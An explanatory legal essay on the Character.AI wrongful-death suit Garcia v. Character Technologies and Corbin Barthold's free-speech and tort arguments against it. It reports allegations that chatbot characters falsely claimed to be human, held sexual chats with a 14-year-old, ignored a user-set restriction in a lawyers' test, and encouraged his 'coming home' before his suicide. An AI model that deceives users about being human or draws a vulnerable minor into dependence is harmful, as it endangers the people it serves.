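# Corbin Barthold on lawsuits over chatbot harm

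## The Garcia case and Barthold's part in the debate

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit over whether the makers of an AI chatbot should pay for the death of a teenager who had grown attached to it. Megan Garcia filed it in federal court in Orlando, Florida, in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14, after months of conversation with a chatbot on the Character.AI app that played Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The parties settled before trial. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, was one of the suit's blunter outside critics. He thinks it was wrong on both free speech and ordinary injury law.

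### What Garcia alleged and how the defendants answered

The facts below, which were never tested at trial, come from Garcia's amended complaint, as summarized by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in her *Order* (2025).

Shazeer and De Freitas were engineers at Google, where they developed LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies. Their app let users talk with "Characters" that imitated celebrities, fictional people or professionals such as therapists. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. The Characters typed "Uhm" and "Heh," displayed moving dots as if someone were typing, and in many cases insisted, when asked, that they were real people.

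Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse at school. Some of his conversations with Characters were sexual. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed his problems to social media. In late February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character. He wrote about coming home to her and received a reply asking him to do so. He died that day.

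The title page of the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) listed claims for wrongful death, negligence, a parent's loss of a child's companionship, and violations of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The amended version that Conway ruled on also included claims for product liability, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Under product liability law, the makers and sellers of a product must pay for injuries caused by a defect or the lack of a needed warning. In strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Garcia's was largely a design-defect claim, meaning that she blamed the app's design rather than a fault in one copy of it. Negligence does require carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone),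 breached it, and thereby caused the injury.

The defendants asked Conway to end the case early. They mainly argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment barred every claim. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops government from abridging freedom of speech. It applies to private lawsuits because a court that awards damages for speech is part of the government. Character Technologies relied on the right to receive information, which belongs to readers and listeners and does not depend on who or what is speaking.

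Garcia's lawyers replied that speech requires a human being who means to say something. Bomboy (2025) recounts in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* that they cited a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make speech-like sounds and objected to paying for a business license. The judges refused to hear a free-speech claim on Blackie's behalf because a cat is not a person. The company answered that three sentences in a joking footnote settled nothing about listeners' rights. That seems right on that narrow point, since nobody had argued that Blackie's audience had a right to hear him.

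### The order of May 2025

Conway's order, signed on 20 May 2025, granted the defendants very little. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, and the test at that stage favors the plaintiff because the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks only whether they support a plausible legal claim.

Conway ruled on the speech question in two steps, the first in the company's favor. Litigants usually cannot assert other people's rights, but the Supreme Court had let a beer vendor challenge an age limit on behalf of her young male customers, and a lecturer challenge a contraception law on behalf of unmarried people. She thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, so it could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. In a footnote citing Blackie, she added that the chatbot had no such rights of its own.

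The remaining question was whether the output was speech at all. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court protects. Conway thought they had not explained how chatbots resemble those media, or why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system that generates a chatbot's text) are speech.

She then turned to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's editorial choices about what to include, what to exclude and how to arrange it as protected expression. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same would hold if a platform left those choices to an AI tool, so that perhaps no human made the expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's hypothetical, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold"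 that it is speech "at this stage."

The ruling is narrower than many summaries of it. Conway declined to decide the First Amendment issue in the defendants' favor on the briefs she had, but she did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment. She cited another Florida ruling in which a judge had refused to dismiss a claim on an unsettled point of law early in the case. The defendants could have raised the issue again with more evidence.

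Conway also split her ruling on whether the app was a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, so they have rejected suits blaming video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* for violence or suicide. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design distracted drivers. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some of its allegations concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Others concerned design, such as the app's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of an adequate way to report problems or any way to exclude indecent material, and the Characters' human mannerisms. She treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

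It may not be possible to separate a chatbot's design cleanly from what it says. A missing age check has nothing to do with the chatbot's words, but a programmed "Uhm" is both a design choice and a word on the screen. Conway treated the mannerisms as design without discussing this overlap, and she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects."

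On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty. Florida law does not ordinarily require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son, and Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over an app as a substitute. But Conway found a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, which was sufficient at that stage of the case.

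The rest of the order went as follows.

| Claim or issue | Outcome | Conway's ground |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers |
| Negligence per se (negligence through breach of a statute) | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the sexual chats fell under a Florida law protecting minors online |
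| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real, and the boy allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Subscription fees and personal data could be benefits that the defendants unfairly kept |
| Google as maker of a component | Survived | The underlying model allegedly began at Google and depended on its computing hardware |
| Google as aider and abettor | Survived | Internal Google research on LaMDA's dangers could show actual knowledge, and Google tailored its services to the startup |
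| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed for good | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and Garcia was neither its target nor present |
| Jurisdiction over the founders | Left open | They could renew the objection after 90 days of evidence-gathering on that point |
| Alphabet | Dismissed, with the option to sue again | Garcia had asked to drop it |

The decision did not make anyone liable. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss gets discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, but still has to prove the claims. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), lawyers for Garcia called the decision "truly historic" and praised Conway for reaching the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product. Conway had only allowed Garcia to try to prove that it is.

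### From the order to the settlement

A federal defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait until the case is over to appeal. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the judge can allow an immediate appeal when resolving a debatable and controlling question of law might end the case much sooner. Character Technologies asked for an immediate appeal on the speech question. FIRE, which is not a party, offered a friend-of-the-court brief in support. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued partly that the first decisions on a new medium tend to shape later ones, and that uncertainty discourages speech in the meantime. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also urged an immediate appeal in their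 *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

Conway denied all four requests to file these briefs, calling such briefs unhelpful, according to *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (Mealey's, 2025). A week later, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (MLex, 2025) reported that she had also refused the appeal, because the case would go forward even if the defendants won on appeal and because the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to review the ruling. The first reason presumably follows from the product ruling, since a claim about age checks does not depend on whether a chatbot's words are speech. Her refusal is easy to understand because the rule on early appeals is meant to save time in the case at hand, though Barthold and his allies think the question was far too important to leave with one trial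 judge.

So the case continued in Orlando. In August 2025 one of the founders renewed his objection to being sued in Florida, and Garcia was still opposing him that December, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a chronology drawn from court dockets, records that the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had reached a settlement in principle through mediation. The court dismissed the case but left open the option of reviving it. The deal was part of a wider settlement with other families, which a California probate court approved in July.

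On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," without naming any lawsuit, and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward. CBS News confirmed the filing in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* and added that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property.

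According to Moen's reading of the docket, Garcia's side dismissed the suit with prejudice three days after the filing, so they cannot bring the same claims again. The terms are not on the docket. Moen adds that, as of late October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Conway's May 2025 order therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

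### Barthold's part

Barthold is Internet Policy Counsel at TechFreedom, which describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan technology policy think tank, and he hosts its *Tech Policy Podcast*. He came to *Garcia* as a commentator and had no part in arguing it. His public statements on the case and the issues around it include these:

- **July 2025:** a conversation on FIRE's podcast *So to Speak*, recorded a few days after Conway turned the outside briefs away. It holds his fullest remarks on *Garcia*.
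- **November 2025:** a panel on AI and children, hosted by the news site Broadband Breakfast.
- **9 March 2026:** an episode of his own podcast titled "Barrett's Moody Concurrence: Oddly Popular, Wholly Wrong," about the opinion on which Conway had relied.
- **12 March 2026:** an article for the website Techdirt, "Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots."
- **March 2026:** a TechFreedom paper, "AI + 1A: Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence."

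The July conversation is the liveliest of these and needs the most care. FIRE's *So to Speak podcast transcript* is an unedited rush version of an off-the-cuff discussion. All three speakers were on the same side, and none defended Garcia or Conway's reasoning. The host, Nico Perrino, works for FIRE. The other guest, Ari Cohn, had written FIRE's rejected brief and used to work at TechFreedom. Barthold called the death "absolutely tragic" and the suit "a real loser as a matter of tort law" (the law of civil injuries). His own show, Tech Policy Podcast, later ran the conversation as an episode, *Beware the Butlerian Jihad*, whose summary describes the suit as "bogus."

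The paper is a more deliberate statement, directed mainly against legislation. In TechFreedom's announcement, Barthold said that most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, would fail strict scrutiny. Under that test, a restriction on speech stands only if it is the least restrictive way of serving a compelling government interest. He acknowledged that states have some room to act, but called it narrow. A statute differs from a grieving mother's claim for damages, but to apply his argument to both, Barthold needs the premise that what a chatbot writes is speech.

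## Barthold's case that chatbot output is speech

Barthold makes two arguments that chatbot output is speech. The first is based on the reader's right to receive information, and the second on the role of the company, which he compares to an editor. He makes both in his TechFreedom paper, *AI + 1A* (2026), and again in a shorter essay that April, *AI and the First Amendment* (2026). He thinks the first argument is stronger, and he tells people who dislike technology companies that they can ignore the second. He also has to address the Supreme Court opinion that Conway relied on.

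### Barrett's question

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a curated feed, such as Facebook's News Feed, is the platform's own expressive product. Barrett joined her and added a short concurrence, mainly to advise platforms to challenge such laws one function at a time. She wrote that the First Amendment protects a function only if it is inherently expressive, and that algorithms can make that hard to determine.

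Barrett thought the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to remove posts promoting a certain candidate, even if the platform builds an algorithm to find them and nobody reviews the deletions, because people made the decision and the algorithm carries it out. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also wondered about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful posts. If a large language model works out what is hateful, perhaps no human has chosen to exclude a particular point of view.

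Conway applied this last example to a chatbot, though it fits only loosely. Barrett had in mind software that deletes posts written by people, whereas Character.AI's model composed the messages itself. This difference could help either side, because a chatbot's sentence is less directly connected to a human author than a Facebook post is, but more directly connected to the company, which trained the model that produced it.

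Barrett left her questions open, writing that the facts of a case might undermine or vindicate a platform's claim to protection. Barthold complains that some judges have treated her questions as conclusions. He names Conway, as well as a federal appeals court and a North Carolina judge in a case against TikTok. On FIRE's podcast he said he had never seen a concurrence do so much damage.

He is right that the concurrence decides nothing, though the charge is a little unfair to Conway, who used it as a reason to leave the matter open. Barrett's doubts also matter more than he allows. According to SCOTUSblog's page on *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, four justices, including Barrett, joined Kagan's opinion in full. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined only parts of it, and not the part about feeds. Without Barrett, the passage that Barthold's second argument needs most would not have had a majority.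 The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, agrees with the majority about curated feeds but treats Barrett's concurrence as a complication for the same reason.

### The reader's right

In his paper Barthold goes through eight Supreme Court cases, from 1943 to 2017, in which justices recognized a right to receive information. These three are the most useful for chatbots:

- ***Smith v. California* (1959):** Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who is responsible for the contents of every book will stock fewer of them, so that the public loses lawful books as well.
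- ***Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965):** A federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court held that the postcard requirement violated his rights as the addressee.
- ***Stanley v. Georgia* (1969):** Officers searching a man's home for evidence of bookmaking found obscene films. The Court overturned his conviction for possessing them. Barthold admits that the decision also depends on privacy in the home, but he thinks people should be free to use a chatbot at home too.

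Barthold uses *Smith* to answer the objection that users have a right only to the output that remains after the government regulates the company. He argues that if pressure on a bookseller censors his customers, pressure on an AI company censors its users.

Conway had let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, but their right to receive speech applies only if chatbot output is speech. Barthold thinks it is, and here he also looks to the reader. He judges a text by its effect on the person reading it, and he groups machine output with the ravings of communists and "scrawlings of unknown provenance."

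A weakness in Barthold's argument is that people wrote the leaflets, books and magazines in the cases he cites. He partly concedes this, noting that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing somebody else's right to speak, and that even in *Lamont* humans produced the propaganda. He answers with other passages in which justices value the public's access to information separately from the speaker's interest in self-expression. Those passages support him, but the justices who wrote them were not thinking about text without a human author.

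*Lamont* may help Barthold more than he claims. The *Peking Review* came from China, and Barrett's concurrence restates the rule that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. Under that rule, a reader can have a right to receive a text from a source that has no right to send it. A chatbot would be another such source, though it is unsettled whether the source must at least be a person.

Barthold adds that Garcia's suit presupposes that the chatbot's output was expressive, which her lawyers denied. He said on the podcast that she was suing because words had a profound effect on her son, and asked, "How could they do that if they weren't expressive in some meaningful way?" He also compares chatbots to video games, which the Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. A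 chatbot that plays Daenerys Targaryen has a character and dialogue. Conway quoted the same passage but did not find the comparison persuasive.

This is a good argument against the parts of the suit that concerned what the Characters wrote. If Setzer took the Characters for real people, meaningless words could not have persuaded him. The argument is weaker as proof that the First Amendment applies, since Garcia's lawyers could agree that the words meant something to Setzer and still deny that anyone was expressing anything. Words are also not exempt from the law just because they affect people. Courts regularly award damages for fraud, which works through the meaning of words.

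Lamont and Stanley were adults, but Setzer was 14. Barthold's main argument about minors is that the government has no business deciding which ideas a teenager may encounter. He again relies on *Brown*, in which the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors and held that minors have substantial speech rights of their own. He also quotes Molly Buckley, who wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation against a federal bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, on how young people use AI to explore their identities and ask questions without shame. Buckley objected partly on privacy grounds, because a ban on minors requires checking everyone's age, and Barthold makes that point too.

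### The company as editor

Barthold also argues that the company has a speech right of its own. The Court has long protected people who select and arrange material, including newspaper editors, cable operators and parade organizers, and in *Moody* it added social media platforms. He thinks AI companies do comparable work. They choose the text from which a model learns which words tend to follow others, and the output tends to reflect the range of opinion in that text. They then set alignment objectives, the goals and values that further training steers the model toward. They also build guardrails that stop it from giving certain answers, such as instructions for hacking.

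His best example is Google's Gemini, whose image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, apparently because Google had pushed it too hard toward diversity. People blamed Google, which paused the feature and changed it. Barthold argues that nobody would have cared unless they saw the pictures as the result of Google's choices. He also cites a 2025 executive order against "woke AI," which covers only models that the federal government uses, and asks readers to imagine a president applying it to every model in the country.

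These examples show why a law dictating a model's opinions would raise a free-speech problem, but they are less helpful in *Garcia*. As far as the complaint shows, nobody at Character Technologies chose the last message that Setzer received, and it is hard to imagine the company defending that message as its point of view. Kagan partly answered this objection when she wrote that platforms keep their protection even though nobody would attribute an individual post to them. But she had evidence that platforms wrote detailed standards and enforced them. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed. *Garcia* settled before any court had weighed similar evidence about Character.AI.

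Character Technologies had not led with this argument. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's widely read internet law blog, points out that the defendants relied on listeners' rights without claiming to be publishers, which left their own First Amendment role unclear. The post criticizes Conway's remark about words strung together as scornfully as Barthold does.

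FIRE's brief faulted Conway for overlooking "the full array of rights-holders," for reasons slightly different from Barthold's. Cohn, who wrote the brief, stresses people who use AI to speak. On the podcast, he gave the example of a candidate or activist who uses a model to produce campaign material, and said the government could hamper them by forbidding AI output that criticizes officials. Barthold would agree, and he mentions petitions and satire in his paper, but he mostly treats the user as a reader.

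Barthold's two arguments are in some tension. The Court ruled for the bookseller in *Smith* partly because no bookseller can know the contents of every book in the shop, but it protects editors because they choose what to publish. The more control an AI company claims over its output, the harder it is for the company to argue that, like a bookseller, it didn't know what the output contained when that output hurts someone. *Smith* also concerned liability without fault, so it is more relevant to Garcia's strict product liability claims than to her negligence claim.

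### How much human choice is enough

Barthold thinks that a "human choice" test is bad law and that judges could not apply it. To support the legal objection, he cites *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The private organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade had let in nearly everyone but refused a gay group. The Supreme Court sided with the organizers even though they had combined "multifarious voices" without imposing a theme. Barthold infers that they would have had the same protection if they had refused nobody. He argues that a company that lets its chatbot discuss almost anything is in the same position.

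That goes further than the decision, in which the organizers won the right to keep a message out. Barrett took her phrase about choosing "not to propound a particular point of view" from the same opinion. Kagan read *Hurley* to mean that lenient editors are still editors, which helps Barthold. But she also distinguished two older decisions in which the hosts of other people's speech lost because they were not expressing anything themselves. *Hurley* is good authority that a little human choice can be enough, but much weaker authority that none is needed.

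Barthold uses other examples to argue that there is no sensible place to draw the line. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, but nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. No librarian knows every opinion in a large collection. A newspaper editor might run an opinion piece on a gut feeling, as a favor to a friend or because of a coin flip, and judges should not have to determine the reason.

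Pollock, however, could look at a canvas and decide whether to show it, while no employee approves a chatbot's reply before the user reads it. The librarian has not read every book, but each book has an author and a chatbot's reply does not, so neither comparison quite fits. The coin flip is harder to answer, because if protection depended on the quality of a human decision, courts would have to investigate editors' motives, which they rightly avoid. A defender of Barrett could say that she asked only whether a person had made the choice at all. Even then, a judge would have to decide how specific an instruction must be before a model's output counts as the choice of the person who gave it, and Barrett's hypothetical owners did choose to remove hateful posts.

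Under Barthold's rule, some human choice anywhere in the chain, "even way, way up," is enough, and a court should then ask only whether the end product is expressive. Nearly every AI product would pass this test. Discussing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he accepts that agents could someday become so remote from human input that nobody's right of editorial control would be involved. In that case, he would rely on the public's right to read what the agents write. His case therefore ultimately depends on the reader's right and on the Court's willingness to extend it to text with no human author.

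### Whether speech needs a human speaker

The most developed opposing view Barthold addresses comes from "The Post-human First Amendment," a *National Affairs* essay by John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn. By his account, they regard free speech as a natural right of human beings and think modern courts were wrong to extend it to corporations. They would build on Barrett's concurrence to deny First Amendment rights to AI companies and other business corporations. Barthold replies that this would leave Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion page at the government's mercy. He also objects to the slogan "free speech for chatbots," because the rights he has in mind belong to the people who make and use chatbots.

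Citing Barrett is awkward for the essay's wider program, since she wrote in the same concurrence that corporations have First Amendment rights because they are composed of human beings who have them. And even if Ehrett and Littlejohn are right about corporations, they have refuted only the editor argument. The other argument rests on the rights of a chatbot's readers, who are human. To defeat it, Ehrett and Littlejohn would need to show that a human reader has no First Amendment interest in text without a human speaker. They could start from their claim that speech is a human activity.

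Garcia's side took that position in court. One of her lawyers was Meetali Jain, who founded the Tech Justice Law Project. In its account of the ruling, the project described the output as the product of "probabilistic determinations" and concluded that it is unprotected because it lacks the human intention that expression requires. Conway did not adopt this theory, though it is coherent and explains why a sentence might affect a reader without being speech. She agreed with the defendants that the requirement of expressive intent comes from a test for conduct, such as burning a flag, and asked more broadly whether the output was expressive. Jain's own comment, in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, was about a mother's right to sue over a defective product.

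### What a win on this point would be worth

If a court agreed with Barthold that chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment would apply, but the court would still have to decide whether it barred the claim. Barthold acknowledges in a footnote that some plaintiffs might overcome the First Amendment by showing that a chatbot affirmatively facilitated a suicide, though he wants the standard to be demanding. He objects to plaintiffs arguing that the First Amendment does not apply at all.

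He makes other concessions while discussing legislation, and some come close to the facts of *Garcia*. He is "completely open" to the idea that a law forbidding a model to try to persuade a minor to end his life could satisfy strict scrutiny. He thinks a state can probably keep sexually explicit chats from minors. He also grants that a legislature might be able to stop chatbots from falsely claiming to be human, which is close to what Garcia alleged in her deceptive-practices claim. He doubts that children are fooled, but Garcia alleged that her son was, and a trial could have tested that allegation.

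In the paper, Barthold also predicted that the Supreme Court would rule against Colorado in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a counselor's challenge to the state's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. He expected such a ruling to strengthen objections to laws that restrict expert advice from chatbots. As he predicted, the Court ruled for the counselor, 8–1, on 31 March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ 'Conversion Therapy' Ban* (2026). According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026), the majority rejected Colorado's claim that the law regulates professional conduct and held that, as applied to talk therapy, it regulates speech based on viewpoint and must face strict scrutiny.

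That helps Barthold against anyone who calls a chatbot's advice conduct, but it does not help him show that the advice is speech, because Kaley Chiles is a human being and her case did not involve whether a machine can speak. Justice Neil Gorsuch also called the question before the Court "a narrow one," as Mauler and Osorio (2026) note in *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*. Kagan and Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately that states can still regulate professional speech through viewpoint-neutral rules (ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). A rule against encouraging suicide might not be viewpoint-neutral, since it lets a chatbot argue only one side. If it is not, it would have to pass strict scrutiny, which Barthold has already said it might do for minors.

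Barrett's doubts have found support in social media cases. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The judge reasoned that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and is not free speech. Barthold had argued on the podcast that giving users what they want is an expressive choice. A chatbot that flatters its user is also a kind of mirror, but it writes new sentences, so the ruling does not directly apply to it.

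The dispute over chatbots themselves now involves OpenAI. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company. She alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University.

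## Barthold's case against the product and negligence claims

Plaintiffs who sue over a chatbot can try to keep the First Amendment out of the case by blaming how the company built its app rather than what the chatbot wrote. Barthold thinks this is impossible with a machine that only writes. He also thinks *Garcia* would have failed under ordinary injury law, even without a constitutional defense.

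### Design and content

Calling a chatbot a product helps a plaintiff because, as The Dispatch explains, a company cannot escape strict liability by proving that it took reasonable steps to prevent harm. But under the usual rule, ideas and words are not products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), one of the cases Conway cited, a federal appeals court separated the "tangible containers" of ideas from what the ideas communicate. A plaintiff therefore has to find a defect in the container.

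In Garcia's original complaint, her lawyers listed changes the company could have made to its chatbot: no first-person pronouns, no "um" or "uh," no personal anecdotes, no chat window resembling the ones people use with friends, clearer warnings, and sexual material for adults only. In testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids."

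In his paper, Barthold answers that even if a chatbot is called a product, it is one "whose entire function is to emit speech." He contrasts it with his coffee maker, which has a clock but exists to make coffee. Books and films are products too, he argues, and nobody calls them defective for carrying dangerous messages or causing distress. His example of a defective book is one whose binding explodes. He would let the state regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, but not what its chatbot says. The memory feature might therefore be open to regulation as a data practice.

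In his joke about the binding, Barthold accepts the distinction in *James*. He doesn't object to suits over a faulty container, but he disagrees with Conway about what counts as the container. That question is hard because many of an app's features, unlike a book's binding, affect the content.

On FIRE's July 2025 podcast, *Tech check*, Barthold accused plaintiffs of a "motte-and-bailey," in which someone pursues a bold position but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He said they claim to be regulating tools, then target every "um" or the upvote button on social media. Even a thumbs-up, he said, sends a message. Nico Perrino, the host, compared this to regulating the printing press while claiming to leave the press alone. Barthold's paper gives a real example, a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

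The list in Garcia's original complaint supports Barthold on this point. A chatbot that may not write "I" or "I think" has to write different sentences, so a court that awarded damages for those words would be changing what the chatbot writes. The ink tax helps him less because it singled out the press. Product liability is a general law, like the ordinary taxes newspapers have always had to pay. Barthold therefore also needs a rule that even a general law must give way when a court applies it because of what somebody said.

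Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes the design theory seriously. He compares it to a case about software that broke the copy protection on DVDs, in which the court accepted that code is speech but let the law restrict what the code did. But he concludes that *Garcia* is closer to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred an emotional distress claim against people who had picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs. Garcia's alleged harm, he writes, "flows entirely from what the chatbot said."

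Lyons and Barthold ask how the injury came about, while Conway asked where the fault lay. Those questions have different answers whenever a missing safeguard lets harmful words through. *Snyder* is also an imperfect precedent, because the Court relied on the picketers having addressed public issues in a public place, whereas a role-play with a 14-year-old is private and doesn't address a public issue.

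Free speech scholars who dislike Conway's speech ruling disagree about her product ruling. Jane Bambauer, a University of Florida law professor who teaches free speech and injury law, is as critical as Barthold of Conway's doubts about whether chatbot output is speech. But in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, she writes that the product analysis "seems correct to me" because Conway limited those claims and so avoided the defenses that media companies usually raise. Her examples are the missing age check and the lack of controls over indecent content. She does not mention the human mannerisms, where the ruling is hardest to defend. She also points out that Conway wrote of the "ideas or expressions within the app" after declining to call the output speech. That helps Barthold, because Conway can separate the product claims from the app's expression only if the app contains expression.

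A post on Eric Goldman's blog calls the line "illusory" because nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what the app does. It also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the Constitution forbids the government to require one. The post acknowledged that the law might change, and the following month the Supreme Court upheld mandatory age checks for online pornography in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, so the argument no longer works for sexual material.

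### Four complaints, sorted

Barthold has not gone through Garcia's allegations one by one, so his column in this table applies his writing about legislation to her claims.

| Complaint | Under Conway's line | Under Barthold's |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not check users' ages | Design, so it can support a product claim | A burden on access to speech, acceptable only where a user seeks material that minors have no right to see |
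| The app had no adequate reporting tool | Design | Probably not speech, since a complaint button changes nothing the chatbot writes |
| The Characters typed "Uhm" and displayed moving dots | Design | Speech |
| A Character replied, "Please do, my sweet king" | Content, so it cannot support a product claim by itself | Speech |

Barthold and Conway both treat the final exchange, which includes the best-known message in the case, as a matter of content, though Conway traced such exchanges to the alleged design defects.

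They disagree most clearly about the mannerisms. Barthold has the stronger argument about "Uhm," because it is a word the chatbot wrote. The moving dots are a less clear case. If they send a message, as he says a thumbs-up does, the message is that somebody is typing, which is false and close to the kind of deception that Barthold might let a legislature forbid.

Barthold and Garcia are closer on age checks than they appear. Barthold objects to checking age at the entrance to a whole service, and would instead put the check at the source of the potential harm. His examples of narrow laws include some that shield minors from sexually explicit chats "or suggestions of suicide." Under that rule, Garcia could have kept a version of her claim by arguing that the app should have asked her son's age when the conversation turned to sex.

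Barthold's argument does not defeat the claim about the reporting tool, but that claim would have been weak at trial because Garcia would have had to show that somebody would have used the tool in time. Setzer was in love with the character and had no obvious reason to report her, and his parents did not know what he was using.

A complaint about filters might have been stronger. Garcia's lawyers tested the app by creating a character instructed never to kiss anyone or be sexual, and within a few exchanges she kissed the tester. Barthold's main argument rests on readers' rights, and it is hard to use those rights against a claim that an app ignores its user's own choice about what to read.

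The same is true of a claim about how the company marketed the app. Barthold accepts that the government has some leeway to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that concern a commercial transaction and prevent deception. An app store rating of 12 and up comes close to that description. Eric Goldman's blog raises the question of whether Garcia, who was not using the app, would ever have seen a warning. A parent is more likely to see a rating in the store than a notice inside a chat.

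### Who owes a duty to prevent a suicide

Barthold begins his objection to the negligence claim with a default rule that Conway also recognized: without a special or custodial relationship, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide. He cites *Estate of Brennan v. Church of Scientology* (2011), an earlier decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that collects cases on this rule.

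In the paper, Barthold says that the relationship is "typically" required. On the podcast he said more categorically that tort law requires "a special duty of care" and that the company "certainly didn't have" one with this child. That claim is too strong for Florida, where Conway relied on *McCain*, the decision about foreseeable risk, to find a duty without any such relationship. Barthold does not respond to *McCain* in either place.

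The default rule protects a bystander, someone who failed to prevent a death but did nothing to bring it about, while *McCain* applies to someone who created the danger. Under Garcia's theory, the company was not a bystander because it had created the danger by releasing a character that made her son dependent, despite knowing the risks.

Barthold still has a good argument. *McCain* was about a buried power cable. If anyone who publishes something foreseeably upsetting owes the same duty as an electric company, novelists and songwriters owe it too. Conway did not discuss that problem or explain how *McCain* fits with the suicide cases she cited a page earlier.

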